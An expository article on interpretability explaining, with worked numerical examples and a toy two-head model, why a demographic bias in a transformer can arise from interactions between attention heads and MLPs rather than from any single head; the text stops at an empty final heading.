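# Why a bias can be real in a trained model without sitting in any one attention head

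## What a bias is, and how attention heads reach the output

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model revises these vectors layer by layer, then uses the last one to predict the next token. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that gather information from other positions in the text. To explain a trained model's behaviour, researchers often search for the component responsible. They often look at heads because a model has a fixed and fairly small number of them, and because they can switch off a single head and run the model again. Researchers have tried this approach on differences in how a model handles men and women, or other groups.

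For example, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, several thousand short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a nurse. When they swapped only the gendered words, so that a man's biography became a woman's, the log-odds of "professor" fell by about half a unit on average, which cut the odds to about 60 per cent of their former value. The question is which part of the network, or which combination of parts, turns a difference in gender into a difference in predicted profession.

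A bias in a trained model may come from a single attention head, or from a combination of heads, none of which carries it alone. The second case is possible because each layer combines the outputs of its heads before passing them to the rest of the network, where nonlinear layers process the result. Telling the two cases apart requires a precise definition of bias and an account of how a head affects the model's output.

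### Bias as a difference in output

Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's output that depends on an attribute that should not matter, such as gender. The definition concerns only the model's input-output behaviour, not its heads or weights, so a model may represent gender in great detail internally and still have no gender bias on a given question.

To measure a bias, one takes an input $x$, makes a counterpart $x'$ in which only the attribute differs, and compares the outputs. If $F$ is a number that summarizes the output, the bias over a set of inputs is

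$$B = \text{average of } \big[F(x') - F(x)\big].$$

In the biography experiment, $F$ is the logit of "professor" minus the logit of "nurse" (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), and $B$ is about −0.5. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, instead divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" after the prompt "The nurse said that". They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and computed the ratio again. The bias is how far the first ratio is from one, and the second ratio gives a scale for it because "man" ought to change the pronoun. The output can also be a score, as it is for a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) examines how a reward model scores the same answer under two prompts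 that differ only in race or gender.

The attribute also doesn't have to be a social one. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked several open models which of two first names fitted a sentence better, and had to randomize the order of the names because the models' choices also depended on which name came first. This dependence on order is a bias in the same sense, and it raises the same question of where it comes from.

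The definition requires judgement at two points. First, whether an attribute "should not matter" depends on the task. Gender is irrelevant to whether a biography describes a professor but highly relevant to a diagnosis of ovarian cancer, and no measurement settles such cases. Second, it is hard to establish whether the output really depends on the attribute, because every edit changes the wording along with the attribute. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each gender swap with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and alters a similar share of the tokens. On medical exam questions, the swap changed 14.9% of one model's answers and a paraphrase changed 14.1%, so a search for the head behind those changes would probably have found one that is sensitive to wording. The biography effect remained after the same comparison.

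The measured bias also depends on the choice of $F$. In the biography experiment, the gap between the two logits had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed which profession had the higher logit. Counting changed decisions would therefore have made the model look almost unbiased.

Engineers also use the word "bias" for a constant vector that a layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix. This kind of bias has no special connection with social groups or answer options. The feed-forward layer in the original transformer, for example, computes $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are bias parameters. The formulas below omit these parameters without losing generality because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, one can fold them into the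 weights by adding a dimension that always equals one.

### One input through a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer with vectors of size 512 and eight heads of size 64 in each attention layer. We can show the same steps in a much smaller block, with vectors of size four and two heads of size two. The input is the three tokens "The nurse said", and the model predicts the next word from the third position. The vectors entering the block are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.

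Each head $h$ first computes a *value vector* at every position by multiplying the vector there by its own 2×4 matrix:

$$v_j^h = W_V^h x_j.$$

The head then needs weights that determine how much each position contributes. Two more matrices of the same shape produce a query vector $q_3^h$ for the current position and a key vector $k_j^h$ for every position. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key size, gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

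$$A_j^h = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_3^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The *head output* is the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$z_h = \sum_j A_j^h\, v_j^h.$$

Suppose the first head has weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on the three tokens, with value vectors (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Its output is then $z_1 = (1.6,\ 0.3)$, and most of it comes from "nurse". Suppose the second head's output is $z_2 = (0.5,\ 1.0)$. Elhage and colleagues call $z_h$ the "result vector". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and altering behaviours inside language models, uses "head output" for the vector one step later, after the output matrix. Here "head output" always means $z_h$.

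Concatenation places the two outputs end to end, giving (1.6, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0). The *output matrix* $W_O$, which is 4×4 in this example, maps that vector back to the size of the block's input:

$$a = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the first row of $W_O$ is (0.5, 0, 1, −1), the first coordinate of $a$ is 0.5·1.6 + 0·0.3 + 1·0.5 − 1·1.0 = 0.3. Both heads contribute to this number, but we can still split the product into one term per head.

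The block adds $a$ to the vector that was already at the third position:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x_3 + a.$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to it, so at any depth it equals the token embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

Next comes the *MLP*, the feed-forward layer:

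$$x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\, x^{\text{mid}}\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. In the original transformer, it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer there is four times as wide as the residual stream, which would give 16 hidden units in the small example. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all four coordinates of $x^{\text{mid}}$, which combines the contributions of both heads before $\sigma$ acts.

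The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another, so the word "nurse" can affect the prediction at "said" only through at least one head in some layer. Likewise, "she" in the middle of a biography can affect the answer at the end of the prompt only through attention. Heads are therefore a good place to look for the source of a bias, but the information may pass through more than one of them, and a head that carries gender may not also turn it into a judgement about profession.

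A full model stacks many such blocks. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model often used as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that earlier heads have already changed. Most current models also rescale the residual stream before each layer and before the final readout, a step called layer normalization. The formulas above omit this step, as do those of Zhang and colleagues, but the last formula should include it.

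The last step is the *classifier*, which maps the final vector at the last position to one logit per possible token, or per answer:

$$\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(x^{\text{final}}).$$

A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For a question with two answers A and B, only the gap between two logits counts, and with $w_A$ and $w_B$ as the corresponding rows of $W_U$ that gap is

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot \text{LN}(x^{\text{final}}).$$

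*For What Reason?* (2026) calls $w_A - w_B$ the logit difference direction. The bias in the biography experiment is therefore a difference in how far the normalized final vector extends along this direction, depending on the gender of the person described. Every head and MLP in the network may have contributed to that difference.

### Four ways to examine a head

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute, such as the gender of the person in the text, from a model's internal activations, such as the values of $z_1$ on many inputs. The model stays frozen. High accuracy shows that a linear function of that vector can predict the attribute, and comparing probes across heads shows which heads' activations predict it best.

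*Ablation* means replacing a head's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measuring the change in $F$. Using the average is often safer because it lowers the risk of creating activations that never occur in normal operation (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). *Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) writes ablation as a mask that multiplies each $z_h$ by $m_h$ before concatenation, so setting $m_h$ to zero removes the head.

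*Activation patching* replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes running the model on a counterfactual prompt, storing the activation, and then inserting it into a run on a clean prompt to see how the output changes. For the biographies, this means running the model on a man's biography with one head's output taken from the female version. Unlike ablation, which removes everything a head supplies, patching changes only what differs between the two inputs.

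*Direct attribution* projects what a head adds to the residual stream directly onto the classifier or, for two answers, onto the direction $w_A - w_B$. *MURANO* (2026), a software framework for such experiments, describes the result as an estimate of the component's contribution to a chosen logit. It captures the head's direct effect, which is the contribution that reaches the output without passing through any later layer. Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" for a different quantity, the part of an input change's effect that bypasses a chosen component.

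### What a locus would have to satisfy

To say that a bias sits in a particular head is to claim more than any one of these methods can establish. A head is the locus of a bias if it meets three conditions:

1. The bias can be read there. The head's output differs with the attribute, and a probe or a similar test detects the difference.
2. Removing the head's contribution removes the bias. $B$ falls to about zero while the model can still do the task. (A model that can no longer tell professors from nurses at all has no gender bias on the question either, but that would say little about the head.)
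3. Inserting the head's contribution produces the bias. Patching its output from the changed input into a run on the original input shifts $F$ by about as much as changing the whole input did.

These conditions do not always hold together. Suppose a head carries the gender of the person described forward through the text, and the model uses this to choose pronouns. A probe on that head would detect gender almost perfectly, yet the model's answer about profession might not depend on the head at all. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses an attribute, or that the probed component is necessary or sufficient for anything.

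Ablating a head can also remove a bias that a probe can't find in that head. Suppose a head's output is identical for men's and women's biographies, but a certain MLP unit stays at zero without the constant input it provides. Another head carries gender information to the same unit. Ablating the first head shuts the unit off and removes the bias, although no probe could find gender in that head's output. Patching in its output from the female biography would change nothing, because the two outputs are the same.

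The reverse happens when two heads carry the same signal and a later layer responds fully to either. Inserting one of them is enough to produce the bias, but removing one leaves it in place. Kadem and Zheng raise this problem with widely used criteria for judging explanations of a model. These criteria test whether removing the supposedly important components does damage and removing the others does not. They assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, which is often false in a transformer.

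A search may therefore fail to find a locus for several reasons. The bias may be spread thinly over many heads, or several heads may each hold a copy of it. It may come from an interaction between heads and appear only when certain outputs occur together. Or the measurement may be at fault, for example if the test detected sensitivity to wording and there was no gender bias to find. Ablating suspect heads one after another would then remove no bias. If the bias is real but thinly spread, it should shrink gradually as a dozen heads are ablated, while a duplicated bias should persist until the last copy is gone. A bias that depends on an interaction might vanish with the first head.

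## Where head contributions add up and where they stop adding

The outputs of different heads first come together at concatenation, and the output matrix only adds up their contributions. If a bias comes from an interaction between heads, that interaction has to arise in a later step.

### The sum over heads

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, write the attention layer in its usual form, with one matrix multiplying the concatenated head outputs. To turn this into a sum, cut the matrix into vertical blocks, one per head. In the two-head example $W_O$ has four columns. The first two only ever multiply $z_1$, and the last two only ever multiply $z_2$. If $W_O^1$ and $W_O^2$ are the two blocks, then

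$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 z_1 + W_O^2 z_2.$$

This is an exact identity, and it holds for any number of heads. (Papers that write vectors as rows have $z_h W_O^h$ instead.)

The earlier example gave only the first row of $W_O$. Suppose the whole matrix is

$$W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With $z_1 = (1.6,\ 0.3)$ and $z_2 = (0.5,\ 1.0)$, the first head contributes (0.8, 0.3, 1.6, 0.6) and the second contributes (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5). Their sum is (0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 2.1), the same result as multiplying the concatenated vector by the full matrix. Every coordinate of the sum depends on both heads, but concatenation creates no interaction between them, since removing the second head subtracts the same four numbers whatever the first head's output is.

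Similar heads may well carry overlapping information, but their outputs still add. Cordonnier and colleagues found that the heads in a layer of BERT, an early Google language model, share much of what they use to compute their attention weights. About a third of the available dimensions captured nearly all of the combined query-key matrix.

The sum extends to the whole network because the final vector in the residual stream is the token embedding plus one term for each head and each MLP. If the classifier were a fixed linear map, and no head or MLP affected a later one, the bias $B$ would be a sum of one number per head. Two copies of the same signal would then contribute twice as much as one, and removing one would halve the effect. So a duplicated bias can survive the loss of one copy only if there is a nonlinear step somewhere.

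### Five steps that break the sum

To see whether a step preserves additivity, compute its output with neither head, with each head alone and with both. If the change from adding both differs from the sum of the two separate changes, the step has made the heads interact. (The difference becomes a formal interaction term, related to the curvature of the function, in the later section on ablation and patching.)

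Normalization breaks the sum because every head affects a shared denominator. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean, the learned parameters and a constant factor, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

In a simple example, the residual stream has two coordinates, and the next layer uses only the first, after the stream is divided by its length. Without the heads, the stream is (0, 5). The first head adds (12, 0), which makes the length 13 and the normalized first coordinate 12/13, or 0.92. The second head adds (0, 4), which on its own leaves the first coordinate at zero. With both heads, the stream is (12, 9), its length is 15, and the normalized first coordinate is 0.80. The second head adds nothing to the first coordinate, but it lowers the normalized value by making the stream longer.

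Researchers often avoid the problem by keeping the denominator from the original run. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this fixed-denominator attribution for each head in GPT-2 small with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalizing again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. The researchers then replaced normalization with a fixed scaling and fine-tuned the model to work without it, and the difference fell to zero.

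A change in the denominator also rescales everything else in the stream. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but normalization and the classifier, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Here $\ell$ is the original logit, $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own contribution, and $S$ and $S'$ are the denominators before and after ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and ablation shrinks the denominator so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the head's contribution. The same formula applies to a gap between two logits. For a biography with a gap of 15, a 2% change in the denominator would shift the gap by 0.3, more than half the average gender bias in the biography experiment.

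In the MLP, the heads add up to the input of each hidden unit, or neuron, but not to its output. If $w$ holds a neuron's input weights and $r$ is the rest of the residual stream, the neuron computes (ignoring normalization)

$$n = \sigma\Big(w \cdot r + \sum_h w \cdot W_O^h z_h\Big).$$

Each head's share of a neuron's input is a dot product, which Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) use in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* to score how strongly the head activates the neuron. They studied neurons whose output weights favour one particular next token, in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. For each neuron, they took the prompts that activated it most and called a head active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". For the "number" neuron, one head was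 active for rankings ("number one") and another for identification numbers ("passport number").

In the running example, suppose a neuron has input weights (0, 1, 0, 1). The first head's score is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the second's is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. If the rest of the stream contributes −2.5, the neuron's input is −1.6 with the first head alone, −0.5 with the second alone and 0.4 with both. After the ReLU, the outputs are 0, 0 and 0.4. The heads' scores add exactly in the input, but we can't predict from either score alone whether the neuron will be active.

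Attention in later layers multiplies things that earlier heads have written. One earlier head may change the query at the current position by $\Delta q$ while another changes the key at a different position by $\Delta k$. The new attention score, before scaling, is

$$(q + \Delta q)\cdot(k + \Delta k) = q\cdot k + \Delta q\cdot k + q\cdot \Delta k + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k.$$

The last term, $\Delta q\,\Delta k$, is nonzero only if one head changes the query and the other changes the key. Suppose queries and keys are one-dimensional, with $q = k = 0$ and $\Delta q = \Delta k = 2$. The score is 0 with either head alone and 4 with both. If there is one other position, with a score of 0, the attention weight stays at 0.50 with either head alone and rises to 0.98 with both. The weight then multiplies a value vector, which a third head may have changed.

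A standard test case shows how much one head's effect can depend on another head. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Some heads copy a name to the output, and others make the correct name less likely. A group of earlier heads, the S-Inhibition heads, directs later heads' attention away from the repeated name. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that removing one S-Inhibition head halved the effects of two later heads that make the correct name less likely, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41.

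The softmax at the end turns additive logits into probabilities that aren't additive. With two possible answers and a logit gap $g$, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

When the gap is zero, a head that adds 2 to it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. A second head that adds another 2 raises the probability only to 0.98. Either head alone raises the probability by 0.38, but together they raise it by only 0.48.

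Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, ran into this problem while trying to divide the probability of each generated token among its sources, in order to detect statements that a model's retrieved documents don't support. For whole layers they apply the classifier to the residual stream before and after each layer adds its output. The differences, with a final correction for normalization, sum exactly to the token's probability. This doesn't work for heads in the same layer, because the probability changes from adding each head separately don't sum to the layer's change. Lu and colleagues therefore compute each head's contribution $\Delta z_h$ to the token's logit, where the heads do add, and divide the layer's probability change $\Delta P$ in proportion to the exponentials:

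$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P \cdot \frac{e^{\Delta z_h}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta z_j}}.$$

The shares now sum to the right total only because the formula forces them to. Suppose a layer raises a token's probability by 0.20, and its two heads contribute 2 and −1 to the logit. The formula assigns 0.19 to the first head and 0.01 to the second, so it credits part of the increase to a head that lowered the token's logit. These scores may still be useful features for a detector, but we can't use them to predict what would happen if we removed a head.

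The last step is the decision. A yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5 computes

$$d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a decision changes when a score that starts at zero passes 0.5. If two heads each add 0.3, neither changes the decision alone, but together they do. If each adds 0.6, either one is enough and the second makes no difference. The heads' contributions to the score add up in both cases, but someone who counted only decisions would conclude that the heads depend on each other in the first case and duplicate each other in the second. Measuring scores instead removes this kind of interaction and the one from the softmax. Interactions from MLPs, later attention and normalization inside the network generally remain.

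### Direct and total effects

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) rely on additivity to find heads that favour particular answers. They studied biases such as the tendency of language models to choose option A or to repeat the label of the last example in a prompt. After deriving the sum over heads, they state that each head's contribution to the final prediction is "independent and interpretable". They then project each head's output at the last token onto the answer labels and mask the heads that favour the same label on almost every input.

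The heads' direct contributions to each logit add up as long as the denominator in the final normalization stays fixed. Their total effects, meaning the change in the output when we remove a head and let every later layer recompute, do not add up this way. Even the direct contributions are not causally independent, because a head in layer 16 computes its output from what the heads in earlier layers have written.

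Rushing and Nanda illustrate the difference between a head's direct contribution and the effect of removing it with a head that adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components, including normalization, make up the other 0.3. Over a million tokens of text, they found many heads in Pythia-1B whose removal was partly compensated for in this way on average. The compensation was very uneven, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

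A later layer can also cancel a head's output during normal operation. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) traced the output of one first-layer head in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads two layers later wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers blocked the path from the first-layer head to the value vectors of those six, the cancellation largely stopped. Projecting the first-layer head's output onto the classifier assigns that head a direct effect, even though most of the output is no longer in the residual stream when the classifier is applied.

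Removing several heads at once can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used the task with Mary and John and removed eleven heads that copy the name or act as backups for those that do. The model's margin for the correct name fell by 1.30, although the separate effects summed to only 0.67. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found the opposite in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The separate effects of removing two heads summed to 2.244, but the effect of removing both was only 0.732. At least one of the heads must therefore have done more damage when removed alone than the pair did when removed together. The study describes the pair as redundant, but if the heads were copies that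 could compensate for each other, removing one would do little damage. Both heads are in the first layer, where the output matrix adds their outputs exactly, so the interaction must come from later computation.

A head and an MLP can also have non-additive effects, as pairs of heads can. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) removed a head and an MLP from different blocks of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separately and together. In all three cases it tested, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by a non-negligible amount.

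UniBias selects heads by their direct effect but then intervenes on their total effect. A head that appears to push towards "nurse" might have no total effect on the answer, and a head with no visible preference might control another head that has one. Masking the selected heads, along with some MLP components, did improve accuracy across 12 datasets. But Zhou and colleagues tuned the selection thresholds by grid search, so although the improvement shows that the masking works, it is little evidence of whether the contributions are independent.

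### What the decomposition of CLIP leaves out

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, is a convenient case for direct effects because it represents images and text in the same space. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with the vectors of descriptions such as "a photo of a nurse" and picks the closest. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector into a sum of contributions from individual heads and patches of the image. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and patch $i$, the contribution is

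$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at patch $i$ before the layer, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ maps the result into the shared space. Summing over patches gives one vector per head. The dot product of that vector with a description measures how far the head moves the image towards that description. Dividing by the length of the image vector, as CLIP does, rescales the scores for all descriptions equally, so it doesn't change which is closest.

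Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered accuracy in one version of CLIP only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. The paper therefore concentrates on the heads in those four layers and labels each with the descriptions that best account for its output. Some heads turned out to represent shapes, colours, locations or counting.

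The decomposition is exact only for a given run of the model, because it takes the mean and standard deviation for the final normalization from that run and treats them as constants. It also ignores the effects of one layer on the next. Some heads had no clear role of their own. One explanation the authors suggest is that certain heads make sense only when considered together, which a head-by-head description would miss.

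The MLPs have a small direct effect, but they still matter, mostly through the later attention heads that carry their results to the output. In a follow-up, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured what neurons contribute through these heads, keeping the attention weights from the original run. Averaging out these contributions for a single MLP layer reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Accuracy was 52.3% when they instead averaged the neurons' activations and let later layers adjust, and they attribute the difference to later layers compensating.

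The decomposition can assign a bias to a head that didn't compute it. Suppose two early heads supply an MLP with information about gender and clothing, and a neuron responds only to the combination. A late head then moves the neuron's output to the position from which CLIP takes the image vector. The decomposition assigns the whole bias to the late head, although the interaction happened several layers earlier. Splitting the sum more finely can help describe what a head carries. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) does this for pairs of neurons and heads in another version of CLIP, partly because a small number of heads has to cover many concepts, but the terms are still direct contributions to the output.

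### Interactions that come from the metric

Ablating several heads together can change a bias score by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, even when the intervention on the network is additive. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, applied the CLIP decomposition to photographs of people at work. They ablated a head by replacing its term in the sum with its average and leaving the other terms unchanged. The change in the logits from ablating several heads is therefore exactly the sum of the changes from ablating each one alone.

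They measured bias, however, on the predicted professions. For the photographs of each profession they computed Cramér's $V$, which is zero if men and women receive the same distribution of labels and one if gender and label are as strongly associated as possible. With two groups it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g,k}\frac{(O_{gk} - E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}},$$

where $O_{gk}$ is the number of people of gender $g$ with label $k$, $E_{gk}$ is the number expected if gender made no difference, and $N$ is the number of photographs. The model first picks the label with the highest score. The formula then squares the deviations, divides them by expected counts that themselves change with the ablation, and takes a square root.

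For photographs of doctors, $V$ was 0.399. Ablating four heads one at a time changed it by −0.162, −0.044, −0.043 and +0.003, a total of −0.246. Ablating all four together changed it by −0.187. The difference of 0.059 can't come from the network, because the heads' contributions to the logits add.

How closely the heads' effects add up depends on the summary statistic, even when it is computed from the labels the model has picked. Ablating all four heads raised the proportion of female doctors whom CLIP labelled "doctor" by 16.2 percentage points, and the changes from ablating each head separately sum to 16.3. The proportion labelled "nurse" fell by 22.9 points, compared with a sum of 25.1 for the separate ablations. Both proportions are much closer to additive than $V$, which is computed from the same predictions.

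Yasser and colleagues credit one head with 87% of the reduction in $V$ for doctors (0.162 divided by 0.187). By the same calculation, the four heads' shares sum to 132%. They would sum to exactly 100% if the measure were the average gap between two logits.

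## A two-head model with a bias in neither head

One layer with two attention heads is enough to produce a bias that is in neither head. The model here has no normalization, each head always attends to the same token, and the bias is a difference between raw scores, so only the MLP can make the heads interact.

### The model and its bias

The model scores job applicants. Its first head attends to the applicant's name and outputs $a = +1$ for a man or $a = -1$ for a woman. Its second head attends to the graduation year and outputs $b = +1$ for an older applicant or $b = -1$ for a younger one. All four combinations are equally common, so gender and age are independent.

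The residual stream has three coordinates. The first head writes $a$ to the first coordinate, the second head writes $b$ to the second, and the MLP writes its result to the third. The MLP has two neurons and computes

$$m = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1.$$

The classifier reads only the third coordinate, so the score $F$ is simply $m$.

| Applicant | $a$ | $b$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Score |
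|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older man | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Younger man | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Older woman | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Younger woman | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The first neuron is active only for older men and the second only for younger women. In every row the score equals the product $ab$, which is positive when the two signs agree and negative when they differ. Older women and younger men, the disfavoured group, score 2 points lower than everyone else.

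If neither gender nor age should matter, this gap is a bias in the sense defined earlier. The attribute is the applicant's group, $g = ab$. Changing either gender or age moves an applicant to the other group and changes the score by 2.

An audit of gender alone would miss the bias. Changing an applicant from a man to a woman lowers the score by 2 if the applicant is older and raises it by 2 if the applicant is younger, so the average change is zero. The same is true of age. This cancellation depends on the mix of applicants. If 70% were young, women would score 0.4 on average and men −0.4, so the model would appear to favour women.

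### Biases that depend on two attributes

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier with the same structure. It accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts exactly half of each race and half of each gender, so the bias shows up only when the two attributes are considered together. Less artificial cases also occur. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalize outcomes for each attribute separately but leave substantial differences between combinations.

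We can define the group "older women and younger men" by gender and age, without looking at the model's errors. This distinguishes it from contrived groups such as the set of people a classifier misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that fairness can't extend to every conceivable subgroup, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to that set. In July 2020, a US federal appeals court accepted that employees can bring discrimination claims based on sex and age together, a decision discussed in *Tenth Circuit Ruled in Favor of Sex-Plus-Age Claims of Discrimination* (2021).

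There is some evidence of a similar pattern in a language model. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés in June 2024 and then score them from 1 to 100. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men, so the direction of the gender difference depended on age. With each additional year of age, men's scores rose 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.6 points more over forty years. Age also had an effect of its own, since older women scored higher than younger women. But because ChatGPT wrote the résumés, those of older and younger applicants also differed in content, which may explain part of the result.

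Other biases depend mostly on one attribute. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two applicants, and changed only the name and graduation year of one of them. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models chose the other applicant more than half the time. Across eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. It averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Age therefore accounts for a large part of the range, and an audit of age would have found the bias.

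Even when a bias shows up in a single attribute, it is useful to look at combinations of attributes. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when asked which age group benefits organizations more, and recommends checking whether the preference holds for both men and women. Real biases probably mix the effects of single attributes with interactions between them. The two-head model contains only the interaction, so it is easier to see how each method responds to it.

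### What each method reports

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict an applicant's group from the first head, so the probe receives only $a$. Half of the men and half of the women are in the disfavoured group, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than chance. The same holds for $b$. A probe for gender would be perfect on the first head, but gender alone does not predict the score.

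A least-squares probe on both heads chooses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $c$ to minimize the average squared error in predicting $ab$. Since $a$, $b$ and $ab$ all average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, this error is

$$\text{average of } (ab - w_1 a - w_2 b - c)^2 = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + c^2.$$

The minimum is at zero for both weights and the constant, so the probe makes the same prediction for every applicant.

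A linear probe that sorts applicants by a threshold can do a little better. The rule "favoured if $a + b > 1$" gets three of the four cases right and misclassifies only younger women. No linear rule gets all four. To classify both kinds of favoured applicant correctly, it would need

$$w_1 + w_2 + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 + c > 0,$$

and adding these gives $c > 0$. The two kinds of disfavoured applicant require $w_1 - w_2 + c < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + c < 0$, which together give $c < 0$. After the MLP the problem disappears, because the third coordinate is the group itself and a probe there is perfect.

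Direct attribution gives both heads a score of zero because their outputs, $(a, 0, 0)$ and $(0, b, 0)$, each have a dot product of zero with the classifier's weights, $(0, 0, 1)$. It attributes the whole gap to the MLP.

Ablation gives the opposite impression. Replacing $a$ with zero, which is also its average, leaves

$$m = \text{ReLU}(b) + \text{ReLU}(-b) - 1 = |b| - 1 = 0.$$

Ablating either head alone gives every applicant a score of 0 and removes the gap of 2. Ablating both gives everyone a score of −1, which also removes the gap. The two individual effects sum to 4, although ablating both heads together reduces the gap by only 2. Treating these effects as shares would make each head responsible for the entire bias. Dividing the gap equally would assign 1 to each head.

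Both heads fail the first of the three conditions for a locus, because the group can't be read from either one. They pass the second, because removing either one removes the bias.

For the third condition, we patch one head's output from a disfavoured applicant into the model's run on an older man. If the disfavoured applicant is an older woman, patching the first head lowers the score by 2 and patching the second does nothing. If the applicant is a younger man, the results are reversed. Averaged over the two applicants, each head produces half of the bias, so neither is the locus.

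### Three models for comparison

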